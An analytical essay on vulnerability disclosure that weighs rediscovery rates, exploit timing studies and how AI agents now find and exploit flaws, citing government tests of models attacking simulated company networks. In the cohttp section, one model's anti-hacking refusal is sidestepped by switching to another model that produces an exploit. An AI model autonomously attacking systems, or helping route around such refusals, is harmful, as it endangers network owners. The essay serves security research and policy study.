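Exploiting the IIS flaw behind Code Red was about as far from a first attack as possible, because an attacker could install a copy of the server at home, crash it repeatedly without anyone noticing, and then publish what worked. Hiding how the server worked would have gained Microsoft little. Microsoft also could not tell all the legitimate owners about a fix without telling attackers too. Both points favour disclosure, but not necessarily on the first day. Security experts told Swire that knowledge of an attack often spreads surprisingly slowly, because unskilled attackers follow a script and get stuck when a step fails. That leaves time to prepare a patch before announcing the flaw. A well-packaged tool shortens that time, and so would an AI agent able to work out why the step failed.

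Master-keyed locks are physical, but on Swire's factors they resemble the web server more than the pit. A tenant with an ordinary key could make repeated attempts without arousing suspicion, and the trick had circulated as folklore for years, so secrecy had mostly failed before Blaze wrote about it. Disclosure helps defenders less than it does with software, because a building's owner cannot fix a lock by downloading a patch. The owner can stop using master keys where security matters most, or buy a resistant design, but these fixes are slower and cost more. Swire's model therefore supports publication here too, but less strongly.

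Dave Aitel, who ran a security company, was unconvinced by this. He pointed out that a researcher can run a program as often as necessary, and Swire replied that this was exactly his point. In *Re: Security & Obscurity*, Aitel (2004) then objected that Swire used "attack" to mean both studying a program on one's own machine and breaking into somebody else's. Both were partly right. An attacker who has a copy of the software can practice on it indefinitely, but one who wants to break into a company's custom-built system has to probe the system itself and may get caught, so secrecy is more useful there.

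They also disagreed about how hard flaws are to find. Programmers had told Swire that finding them takes a lot of work and expertise, while Aitel joked that it could not be very hard, given what most vulnerability researchers earned. The model cannot settle this. As Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) observed, it rates its factors as high or low, without numbers. It is good at showing which facts matter, but when disclosure helps both sides a lot, it does not show which side benefits more.

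### AI laws and model restrictions

Defenders of publication have long worried that rules aimed at attackers will frighten off researchers instead. In 2001 the US recording industry threatened to use copyright law against Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, and other academics to stop them publishing flaws in a copy-protection scheme for digital music. In 2026 defenders worry that researchers will lose access to AI models before they have anything to publish.

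*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by the advocacy project Disclose.io, examines ten bills, four of them now law, in seven US states. None of them regulates security researchers or makes them liable. They require large AI developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, among other things. But a Michigan bill includes in those risks any sufficiently destructive cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", and does not distinguish criminals from testers who have a client's permission. Laws in California and elsewhere cover only attacks carried out without meaningful human oversight. That limit protects a person who uses a model as an assistant, but perhaps not one who sets an AI agent to scan a client's network unattended.

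These provisions concern disasters. The Michigan bill counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure over 100 people. California's threshold is similar but starts at 50 people. No authorised test comes close to causing that much harm. Disclose.io accepts this but argues that developers will comply by restricting any capability that could in theory contribute to such a disaster, and so will have one more reason to refuse requests that look like hacking but might be legitimate.

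Disclose.io labels this an inference and acknowledges that AI companies were refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills. To show that the laws deter research, someone would need to find that refusals of legitimate requests rose after the laws took effect, and by more than the companies' own policies would explain. The broader complaint about model restrictions does not depend on the laws. A filter that cannot tell whether a tester has permission will stop some honest work, while a criminal can switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. How much defenders lose depends on how far ahead the restricted models are of the open ones, and on whether verified researchers can get access.

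Connecticut's law avoids part of the problem by defining a cyberattack as access without authorisation, so a test done with the owner's permission does not count. Disclose.io wants other states to copy this definition. It also wants a legal safe harbour, which none of the ten bills contains, to prevent developers from treating an authorised test as misuse.

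## Would attackers find the method anyway?

Hobbs argued that rogues already knew how to pick locks. A related argument is that attackers who don't know a method today will soon discover it themselves, so withholding it delays them very little. Some people take this as a reason to publish. Others conclude only that the software's maker should fix the flaw quickly, since attackers will soon find it whether or not anyone publishes it.

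The argument depends on how often and how soon a second party finds the same flaw. If outsiders rediscover a fraction r of secret flaws each year, at a constant rate, the chance that someone finds a particular flaw within t days is 1 − (1 − r)^(t/365). Two studies from 2017 gave quite different estimates of r.

### Rediscovery before AI agents

RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) used records of 207 exploits that a private research group had built up between 2002 and 2016. Ablon and Bogart thought the collection was fairly similar to what a sophisticated government might hold. If an owner checked the collection once a year and threw out every exploit whose flaw somebody else had found and made public, they would throw out about 5.7% in the median year.

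Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted duplicate reports, cases where two parties independently told a software maker about the same flaw. The abstract of their first version, *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, put the rate at 15% to 20% a year. In October 2017 they lowered it to 12.7%, or 340 of 2,679 serious flaws. They had checked the records by hand and found that many of the duplicates for the Chrome browser came from Google's automated testing system or from one person reporting twice. The revised rate ranged from 3.5% for the encryption library OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android.

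If the rate of rediscovery were constant, RAND's 5.7% a year would mean a 1.4% chance of rediscovery within 90 days, a common disclosure deadline. The original upper figure of 20% would mean 5.4%, and the revised 12.7% would mean 3.3%. But both studies also measured the first three months directly, and their results are far from what a constant rate would produce.

| | Yearly rate | 90 days, at a constant rate | About 90 days, as measured |
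|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 5.7% | 1.4% | 0.87% |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 10.8% | 2.8% | 9.5% |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | 5.9% | 20.2% |

RAND's 90-day figure is low partly because it is a median. In a small collection, many short periods pass with hardly any discoveries. The median for 30-day periods was zero, but that doesn't mean that nobody ever finds a flaw within a month.

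The Chrome and Android figures are high because more than 60% of the duplicates arrived in the first month. This early concentration is probably in part an artefact, because people have little reason to report a flaw once the fix is public, and the records therefore leave out anyone who would have found it later. The 12.7% is the share of flaws that somebody else reported before the maker fixed them, rather than a true yearly rate. The share might well be higher for flaws left secret and unfixed for a full year.

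The gap between the two studies is also smaller than it looks from their headline numbers. In a separate analysis of 127 of the exploits, RAND estimated that the average one survives 6.9 years before an outsider discloses its flaw. At a constant rate, outsiders would disclose about 13.5% of them in any given year, more than double the 5.7%. This analysis left out exploits for software that its makers had rewritten or abandoned, which raises the figure. Still, a good part of the disagreement seems to come from how each team counted.

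The rest of the difference comes from the samples. RAND's exploits were written by specialists who wanted flaws they could use in operations, and who may look in different places from researchers who report what they find. Chrome, Firefox and Android are popular software that many people search, often with the same automated tools, and their rate includes flaws that nobody may ever have managed to exploit. Easier flaws also have more duplicates. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for finding flaws, told Herr and colleagues that its most severe category had duplicates 16.9% of the time and the next category 28.1%.

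Neither study observed the people who matter most here, since criminals who find flaws don't report them. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, the slides for a talk on the RAND study, Ablon acknowledged that the team could compare a private collection only with public knowledge, when the ideal would have been to compare several private collections. If a rival government had found the same flaw and kept quiet, RAND would have counted it as undiscovered. The Shadow Brokers leak provides limited evidence of this hidden overlap. Herr and colleagues report that attackers had already been caught using one of five serious flaws in the leak, but they warn against concluding much from so small a sample.

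With that caveat, the old data suggest that flaws usually stayed secret for the length of an embargo. Within three months, someone else had reported roughly one in ten serious Chrome flaws and one in five Android flaws. Rediscovery was too common for anyone to assume that a secret is safe, but far too rare to support the claim that attackers would have found the flaw anyway.

A low rediscovery rate also calls defenders' search for flaws into question, because fixing a flaw that attackers are unlikely to find prevents few attacks. One critic argued in 2005 that hunting for flaws was of little use for roughly this reason. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) studied Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, using the chance of rediscovery to measure how hard flaws are to find. Contrary to the critic, it concluded that finding and patching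 flaws does make attackers' searches harder.

Discoveries also cluster in time, so no constant rate describes them well. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years, and then a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other. Something may have drawn both of them to the same code. A new AI model could cause similar clusters of discoveries in thousands of programs at once, because everyone with access can use it to search the same code in the same week.

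### What a description was worth in 2024

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 on 15 known flaws, mostly in web applications and other open-source software. When the agent had the public description of each flaw, it exploited 87% of them at least once in five tries, though only 40% of individual tries succeeded. Without the descriptions, it exploited one of the 15 (7%).

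GPT-4's success rate fell from 87% with a description of the flaw to 7% without one. That drop is more relevant here than the 87% itself, which people often cite as a warning about AI, because it shows that withholding the descriptions would have stopped this 2024 agent almost completely. Withholding them might not keep working, though. Even without a description, GPT-4 correctly identified a third of the flaws but couldn't exploit nearly all of those, so it was closer to succeeding than the 7% suggests.

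The study also bears on whether researchers should withhold agents. Fang and colleagues left their prompt out of the public version of the paper, although they offered it on request. But the agent was only 91 lines of code on top of a standard framework, and a competent programmer could probably have written something similar in a few days. Its success depended on GPT-4, which anyone could pay to use, and the other nine models they tried in it exploited nothing. The argument that someone else will produce the same thing anyway is much stronger for a thin layer of software like this than for a difficult flaw in OpenSSL.

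### What newer models can find

By 2026 the 7% was badly out of date. In April, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI had also built a simulated company network that requires 32 steps to take over, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

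A newer version that AISI tested in May did better, taking over the network in six out of ten attempts. In three out of ten, it also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

AISI gave the models access to the networks and told them to attack. Nobody defended the networks, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

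Other developers caught up quickly. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also averaged around 22 of the 32 steps. Willison (2026) pointed out on 30 April, just over three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, that GPT-5.5 was already on general release, unlike Mythos. The research group Epoch AI estimated a bigger gap, with Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. On either account, restricting one model delayed wider access to this level of ability by months at most.

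None of this is quite rediscovery, however, because a model may be very good at finding flaws without finding the particular one somebody is keeping secret. Two teams tested rediscovery more directly, and their results look contradictory.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, chose six flaws in widely used systems software that Anthropic had credited to Mythos, or that they could link to it with high confidence. They gave three other models the file containing each flaw, without saying what was wrong, and allowed each model three attempts at each. Only six of the 54 attempts found the right flaw, five of them by GPT-5.5. The sixth was by a model the paper labels Claude Opus 4.7 but identifies with the identifier of a model from May 2025, so it may be weak evidence about newer models. When a model missed the flaw, it had usually settled too early on other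 suspicious code in the same file.

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) reports much more success with ten cheap models, none of them at the frontier. The test set was 95 flaws that the AI system of AISLE, the researchers' own company, had found earlier. The best model found 65 in four passes, and all ten together found 85. Again, the models were told which files to look at. AISLE sells this sort of analysis, so it has some interest in the result, but it has published the test set for others to check.

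Much of the contrast comes from differences in the flaws. David and Gervais used only low-level systems code. In the AISLE test, the typical model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript, a language common in web applications, but 31% of those in C, the language of most systems software. The scoring also differed, because AISLE's models had four passes and could submit up to five findings in each, while David and Gervais scored each attempt separately. So a cheap model will probably rediscover an ordinary flaw in a web application if somebody tells it where to look, but will probably miss a subtle one in an operating system. The claim that attackers would find the method anyway may therefore be nearly true for the first kind of flaw but false for the second.

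Both tests are also stricter than an attacker would be. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 missed its assigned flaw but found another of the set's six flaws in the same file. David and Gervais rightly counted this as a miss, but an attacker would not mind which flaw the model found.

An attacker who finds a flaw still has to turn it into a usable attack. In RAND's data, this took a skilled developer a median of 22 days. Pesoli and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, warn against treating candidate reports and working exploit chains as interchangeable.

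### Ten minutes after a fix

In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026), a software maintainer, describes a case that supports the view that secrecy no longer gives maintainers time to fix a flaw. In August, somebody privately reported a flaw in cohttp, a library that handles web traffic for programs written in the OCaml language, through the trading firm Jane Street. The flaw, found using Anthropic's model Claude Fable, could let a visitor reach files outside the folder that a web server is supposed to share.

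Before studying the proposed patch closely, Madhavapeddy asked an AI agent to search the affected code for similar problems. Claude Fable refused because of its safeguards against hacking. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese developer, agreed and found several related flaws. The agent also produced a working exploit for a local test server in under a minute.

Madhavapeddy then quietly posted the fix in public so that other programmers could review it. Review normally takes a few days, and a release follows within a week or two. About ten minutes after the fix was posted, requests matching the flaw began to reach Madhavapeddy's website. The fixed version was not yet out, so other users of the library had no update to install.

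Madhavapeddy concluded that embargoes no longer work, because an agent needs only a rough direction and can do the rest of the research itself. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, repeated the story approvingly and quoted the programmer Simon Willison's view that open-source projects need new processes. But neither Schneier nor Willison added a second case, so the evidence is still one maintainer's observation of one server.

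The ten-minute gap is not conclusive, because automated scanners try this kind of request against web servers all the time, and some of the probes might have come that day regardless. Ruling this out would require comparing them with the server's traffic on ordinary days. A probe also doesn't show that anyone broke in. Even if the timing was no coincidence, the attackers were reacting to a published fix, not rediscovering an undisclosed flaw. Researchers were already turning unlabelled Linux fixes into exploits within hours in 2009, so only the speed and the effort spent on a fairly obscure library would be new.

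The agent's search is better evidence about secrecy, but it too began with a disclosure, so the agent knew which code to search and what kind of mistake to look for. Before that private report, an outsider would have had to pick cohttp from many thousands of libraries. If a rough hint is now nearly as useful as the full description was in 2024, hints have become more dangerous, and the cohttp case supports tighter secrecy. Maintainers could write the fix in private, tell fewer people, and publish it only when users can install it.

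I find this reply mostly persuasive, but it has two limits. One commenter on Schneier's post argued that even an embargo notice would be enough of a hint unless its wording was almost meaningless, and that a development team's reaction to the notice could also be a hint. Open-source projects would find that reaction especially hard to hide because they do most of their work in public.

Secrecy also can't stop a second person from finding the cohttp flaw independently. Whoever found it first apparently used a commercial AI model, and someone else could run a similar model over the same library. How likely this is depends on how many people are looking, which nobody seems to know.

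### How fast is too fast?

To be useful, secrecy only has to last until users have the fix. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI vulnerability research, reports that Chrome took a median of 50 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders between 2020 and 2023, and 36 to 45 days in 2026. Flaws whose reports credited an AI system took 16 to 26 days.

In the older data, somebody else reported 6.9% of serious Chrome flaws within a month. If AI made rediscovery ten times as fast, the chance of rediscovery during a month-long embargo would rise to 1 − (1 − 0.069)^10, or about 51%. If the maker also released the fix in ten days instead of thirty, the chance would fall to about 21%. The tenfold figure is invented, but the calculation shows that faster search does not by itself make secrecy useless. The effect also depends on whether fixing speeds up. Pesoli and colleagues think that defenders' capacity to fix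 flaws is now the bottleneck, and Madhavapeddy agrees from experience, because writing a patch that breaks nothing else is more work than finding the bug.

### What a new study would have to measure

The 2017 studies are too old to settle this, and the 2026 tests address a narrower question. A better study would use flaws still under embargo, so that no model could have read about them in training. It would give each group of agents a different amount of information: nothing, the name of the library, the kind of mistake, the file, or the full description. Comparing the first two groups would show how much a rumour naming only the library helps. The tests by AISLE and by David and Gervais can't show this, because every model in them started with the right file.

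It would also need to record the cost and time of each success, and how many false leads came with it. In the AISLE test, models produced between three and four findings for every flaw they correctly rediscovered, and an attacker would have to sort through them all. The test should also count any other exploitable flaws the models find, but separately. It should use several models, including open-weight ones, to see whether two people with different models would find the same flaws. AISLE's results suggest that they often wouldn't, since one pass from each of four models found slightly more flaws than four passes of the best one.

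Laboratory tests can't show how many attackers are searching. To measure that, software makers would have to publish dated records of duplicate reports, marking which came from AI, so that someone could repeat the 2017 count. Those records would still leave out criminals. The nearest substitute is to look for attacks on flaws still under embargo, and to check the cohttp observation by posting harmless decoy fixes and comparing the probes that follow with normal traffic.

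## Does publication lead to more attacks?

When somebody publishes a flaw before a fix exists, attacks on it tend to start sooner and reach more organisations. The evidence that publication also increases the total number of attacks is weaker. The best recent data mostly cover flaws published with fixes, and show no large increase in attacks in the first few months.

Researchers can't observe the same flaw both published and kept secret, so they have to compare attacks on a published flaw with, for example, attacks on the same flaw before publication, on other flaws, or on other companies' products. The most widely quoted statistics include no such comparison.

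### Time to exploit

Security companies often report a "time to exploit", the number of days between a flaw's disclosure (or its patch) and the first known attack. Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns, reported a negative average in *M-Trends 2026*, meaning that the first known attack came, on average, before the disclosure or patch. This average does not show that publication is dangerous or that it no longer matters.

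Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws. They start on three of them 60 days before disclosure and on the other seven 10 days after it. The average time from disclosure to first attack is −11 days, even though attackers exploited most of the flaws only after disclosure. Publication can't have caused the first attacks on the three. It may have caused the attacks on the seven, but the average would be the same if the attackers had found all seven without help. If attackers then get better at finding flaws in secret, the average falls further, although publication has no more effect than before.

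Mosk points out that many zero-day flaws become public because somebody detected an attack. The average also leaves out the great majority of published flaws, which have no known attacks.

Two catalogues of exploited flaws can give very different timing figures and both be right, because they cover different flaws. Rapid7 (2026) found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance in CISA's catalogue had fallen from 8.5 days to 5. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the median in VulnCheck's larger catalogue fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. CISA concentrates on the networks of the US government. Mosk found that it had listed 72% of the exploited flaws in the products of a group of large American firms, but only 6% of those in Chinese firms' products. Many of the Chinese flaws are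 in routers and cameras, where evidence of an attack often takes months to appear. The dates are also approximate. Zero Day Clock, a public website that tracks exploitation, counts a flaw from the day a catalogue listed it, which may be well after the attacks began.

The median can fall without attackers getting faster. If software makers publish twice as many flaws this year and attackers pick at random from everything published so far, the typical exploited flaw will be newer, so the median will fall even though no particular flaw is attacked sooner.

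When attackers exploit a flaw, they often start soon after it is disclosed. Pogorelec's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) takes its headline figure from Rapid7's report on the third quarter of 2026. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026), which uses attack reports from a large network of working servers, gives 63% for 332 exploited flaws. Such figures slightly overstate the share of flaws exploited quickly, because a flaw published in June 2026 and first exploited in 2027 isn't in the data yet. A company deciding how quickly to install patches should still take them seriously, but they don't show how many of the attacks would have happened without publication.

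### The flood of 2026

Data from 2026 can help test whether attacks rise in proportion to the number of published flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January to August, when monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 to 10,740. The group recorded attacks on 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report on the findings.

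Most of the increase in exploited flaws came from those that already had a patch. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* that the monthly average of exploited flaws rose from 10.5 to 18, while zero-days rose from eight to 11. Subtracting the zero-days leaves a rise from about 2.5 to seven a month for the other flaws. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare product versions and to read patches, announcements and proofs of concept, because this is easier than finding new flaws.

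One of their examples is a flaw that a security firm's AI agent found in BeyondTrust's software. Within four days of its disclosure, Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it, and five more had joined by the seventh day. This is what we would expect if the proliferation argument is right. But AI could have made attackers more productive in 2026 regardless of what defenders published. The monthly numbers are also small, and Google's yearly count of zero-days had already moved from 100 in 2023 to 78 and then to 90 (Paganini 2026, *Google GTIG*), so some of the latest rise may be noise.

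Some definitions of a zero-day also group attacks that followed publication with attacks on secret flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls a flaw a zero-day if attackers exploited it before a patch was available. If a researcher publishes an unpatched flaw and attackers copy the method the next morning, Google still counts it as a zero-day, although the attack resulted from disclosure. Mosk uses the publication date instead, but counts attacks on the same day as zero-days, including those that came hours after publication.

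VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), which covers the first half of the year, is less alarming. It found that attackers had exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, about the same as before, although software makers published far more flaws. Of all the flaws newly known to be exploited, 23.4% were attacked on or before the day they were published. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) put that share at 23.6% in 2024 and about 29% in 2025, so there is no clear trend.

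VulnCheck also counted attacks on flaws that researchers had found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws (1.3%), close to the rate for all flaws. Because there were only 14 cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 0.7% to 2.2%. Poireault adds that Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, the programme that gave selected organisations its Mythos model, but only 126 had become published entries by then. Attackers had exploited one of the 126.

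Google's and VulnCheck's findings may be compatible. VulnCheck's catalogue is much bigger, with nearly 500 newly exploited flaws in six months, a third of them in software for running websites. A change could easily appear in one list and not the other.

### The same flaw before and after disclosure

A better test is to follow individual flaws before and after disclosure, because each flaw can be its own comparison. Bilge and Dumitras did this with the 18 zero-day flaws from Symantec's data. Attackers had been using them for an average of 312 days before disclosure, mostly on a small scale. Attacks using 15 of the flaws had reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers, though attacks using the other three infected thousands or even millions. After disclosure, malicious files increased up to 100,000-fold.

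That figure counts distinct files, including repackaged copies, not computers attacked. Disclosure also tells antivirus companies what to look for, so they may recognise files they would otherwise have missed. Bilge and Dumitras had no comparison group of flaws that stayed secret. An attack that is already growing is more likely to be noticed and lead to disclosure, which would make disclosure look like the cause of the growth.

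These problems might explain much of the smaller rises, though not the largest. The result is consistent with disclosure turning a rare, expensive attack into a common one. But it applies only to flaws that somebody had already thought worth attacking, so it doesn't show what happens when a researcher publishes a flaw that no attacker has ever used.

A case from November 2026 comes closer to that. VulnCheck published a large batch of flaws in OpenEMR, free software that medical practices use for patient records, and put decoy copies of the software online in seven countries. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that attacks on the decoys began within a day. The decoys received more than 1,000 attacks over 23 days, from just 12 internet addresses. The attacks targeted eight flaws, six of them new, out of more than 100 OpenEMR flaws that became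 public that month.

The timing strongly suggests that the attackers were reading the announcements. But VulnCheck set up the decoys in response to the publication, so they could not have recorded any attacks during the week before. CISA's catalogue contained none of the OpenEMR flaws when Baines wrote, so a study relying on it alone would have counted no attacks on them.

### When the exploit comes out before the patch

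*Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, a 2021 report by the Cyentia Institute and the company Kenna Security, looks at working exploit code. Kenna's records covered more than 6 billion instances of flaws on 13 million machines and other assets at nearly 500 organisations. Fortinet, a maker of network security equipment, and others provided data on attacks. The flaws dated from 2017 to 2020.

Attacks started 98 days earlier on average when exploit code came out before the patch. Among exploited flaws, those with public code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organisations.

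Cyentia and Kenna also tested the claim that public exploits push organisations to install fixes sooner, and found the opposite. Organisations took an average of 63 days to fix flaws whose exploit was published before the patch, compared with 53 days for other flaws. Rules for detecting attacks on the flaws with early exploits also arrived later. According to Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start*, Kenna's chief technology officer said the research "should remove any doubt" that such publication harms defenders.

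The evidence leaves some doubt about whether publication leads to more attacks. Public exploit code existed for 6.5% of the flaws, attackers had exploited 3.7%, and both were true of 1.3%. So attackers exploited 20% of the flaws with public code but only about 2.6% of those without it. Part of this gap must exist because researchers and attackers both prefer serious flaws in popular products, and would often choose the same ones even if they never read each other's work. Some researchers also write exploits for a flaw because it is already in the news for being under attack.

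Attackers often manage without public code. Help Net Security reports that about two thirds of the exploitation in the study had no known published exploit, although some kinds of attack don't need one. VulnCheck (2026) found that in January 2026, about a third of the 2025 flaws that ransomware groups had used still had no public or commercial exploit. Attackers may well use published code for the other two thirds of those flaws.

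The extra ten days of patching may have more to do with the products than with the exploits. Organisations took about 22 days to fix half of their Google and Microsoft flaws, and about 900 days to fix half of those in Linux and SAP business software. If early exploits are more common in products that people patch slowly anyway, the average patching time for flaws with early exploits will be higher even if no one reacts to the exploits. Slow software makers could also explain part of the 98 days, because the longer a maker takes to release a patch, the more time there is for both a public exploit and an attack to appear first.

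Public code may also make attacks easier to detect, because security companies use it to write detection rules. The rules arrived late, which weakens this explanation but doesn't eliminate it, since some flaws without public code may never get a good rule. Better detection could therefore account for part of the 15-fold difference.

Kenna had a commercial interest in the answer. It sold software that helped companies decide which flaws to patch first, and a finding that public exploits predict attacks makes such software more attractive. Because the dataset is unusually large, this conflict of interest is a reason to repeat the study independently rather than discard its results. At a minimum, the study found neither of two benefits that supporters of early publication promise.

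### Decoy computers in 2002 and 2003

An older study has a much smaller sample but a better comparison. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang published it in 2006, and Mosk cites it as evidence that disclosure and patches raise attacks in the short run. They began with a simple model of an attacker. If someone launches k attacks at random, a fraction n of computers has the flaw, and a fraction θ of those have the patch, then the expected number of successes is

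k × n × (1 − θ)

The attacker compares the gain from these successes with the cost of getting an exploit and using it. Publication makes more attackers aware of the flaw and makes an exploit cheaper to develop, but it also prompts users to protect themselves, which leaves fewer targets. A patch reveals to attackers where the flaw was, but it also raises θ as people install it. Theory can't determine which effect is larger, so they measured it.

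They collected traffic from 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers that nobody has an innocent reason to connect to, over nine weeks spread between November 2002 and December 2003. They drew 328 flaws at random from a public database and searched the traffic for known signs of attacks on each. Some flaws became public during the study while others were still secret, so they could compare the change in attacks on newly published flaws with the change over the same period in attacks on flaws that were still secret.

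By this comparison, publishing a flaw without a patch added 0.74 attacks per day, and releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by 0.48 per day. Announcing a flaw and its patch together, as usually happens at the end of a coordinated disclosure, added about 0.25 per day. On average, the first attack came 16 days after publication when there was a patch and 40 days after when there was none, which suggests that attackers learned from the patches.

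Another calculation on the same data controlled for fixed differences between flaws and for the time and place of each observation. It found that publication added only 0.11 attacks per day, and that a patch added another 0.17 instead of removing any. In a further version that allowed for the passage of time, publication still increased attacks, but patches again reduced attacks on flaws that were already public.

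This instability is unsurprising because only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, so a few of those flaws could shift the averages. Honeypots also record many crude, automated attacks but almost none of the careful ones that target a particular organisation. The attacks they record are only attempts, which do no damage when the target machine is patched.

### Full disclosure against coordinated disclosure

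Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, studied real companies rather than decoys. They compared flaws that became public through full disclosure with flaws that went through coordinated disclosure, which they call limited disclosure. They explain in an article for the LSE Business Review that they had a log of 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. These systems watch a network's traffic for signs of attack.

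Their approach treats an attack on a new flaw as something that spreads through a population, like a new product. A few attackers take it up, others copy them, and growth slows when they run short of fresh targets. A graph of the running total of firms attacked looks like a stretched letter S. The standard equation for such a curve is

N(t) = P / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where N(t) is the number of firms attacked by day t, P is the number the attack eventually reaches, r is how fast it spreads, and m is the day on which it has reached half of P.

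This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the terms. Suppose that attacks on a flaw after coordinated disclosure eventually reach 100 firms, with a midpoint on day 60 and r = 0.1. They reach about five firms by day 30 and 50 by day 60. Suppose that after full disclosure they eventually reach 120 firms, with a midpoint on day 40 and r = 0.15. They then reach about 22 firms by day 30 and about 114 by day 60. The final total is only a fifth higher after full disclosure, but the number of firms reached is more than four times as high on day 30 and more than twice as high on day 60.

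Mitra and Ransbotham found both effects. After full disclosure, the first attack was likely to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the firms. The attacks also ended sooner, and the total number was about the same under both kinds of disclosure. Attacks could reach more firms without becoming more numerous because the curve includes each firm only once, however often attackers try it. For example, the total is 3,000 whether 120 firms receive 25 attacks each or 100 firms receive 30 each.

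They attribute the early end to attackers giving up once their attacks stop working. If so, full disclosure gets defenders to act sooner, as its supporters have always claimed. This is plausible, but the alerts record only what attackers did, and attackers may have moved on to newer flaws.

The same number of attacks can do more harm if they come earlier, because fewer machines have been patched. Full disclosure could therefore lead to more break-ins from the same number of attempts, unless defenders speed up enough to compensate. Mitra and Ransbotham say their results describe a trade-off and don't prove that coordinated disclosure is better.

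The main weakness is that researchers choose how to disclose. Someone who finds an especially serious flaw, or who has given up on an unresponsive software maker, may be more likely to publish at once, and attackers might have exploited those flaws quickly however they were disclosed. The detection problem also applies here, since the systems may simply have recognised some of the apparently earlier attacks sooner.

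Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure sped up attacks most when people were reporting many flaws at once, a finding that matters more now than it did in 2015. They suspect that attackers deliberately pick times when security staff are stretched. If this is still true, posting a flaw without warning would do more harm in a year like 2026 than in a year with fewer reported flaws.

### A sudden rise in published flaws

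Project Glasswing offers the best comparison so far, because it caused a few firms to publish many more flaws very quickly. Mosk compared the 13 firms with early access to Mythos, all of them large and American, with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms barred from using its models. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the second group from the change in the first. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as better tools for attackers everywhere.

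Over six months, disclosures by the firms with access rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or roughly 36 extra flaws per firm each month on top of an earlier average of 29. The number of high-impact flaws rose by about 150%. Mosk repeated the calculation as if the launch had happened a year earlier and found no effect, which suggests that the two groups' disclosure rates were not already diverging.

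The increase is smaller by other measures. Disclosures rose by about 40% relative to those of 26 large non-Chinese firms without early access, though this estimate is less certain. The comparison ends in May 2026 because some of the 26 may have gained access when Anthropic expanded the programme in June. Part of the growth may also be due to an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, which the Chinese firms could not use either. Mosk's estimate of the effect of Mythos, relative to the Chinese firms, drops to a little over 60% after accounting for the release of Opus 4.6 in February.

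Mosk then asked whether attackers had used the extra flaws. Relative to the large non-Chinese firms, the number of flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, which was about as much as disclosures rose. The number that attackers exploited did not change significantly. Both before and after the launch, the 13 firms together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months.

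A smaller share of their flaws therefore came under attack, but the share can be misleading by itself. Before the launch, the firms published about 340 flaws a month and attackers exploited 6.5 of them, or about 1.9%. If the firms publish two thirds more and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls to about 1.1% even though no attacker has given up. Mosk estimates a larger fall, of around two thirds, but treats the estimates as suggestive because they cover only 13 firms. Against the Chinese firms, the fall was clear within one month of publication but not within three.

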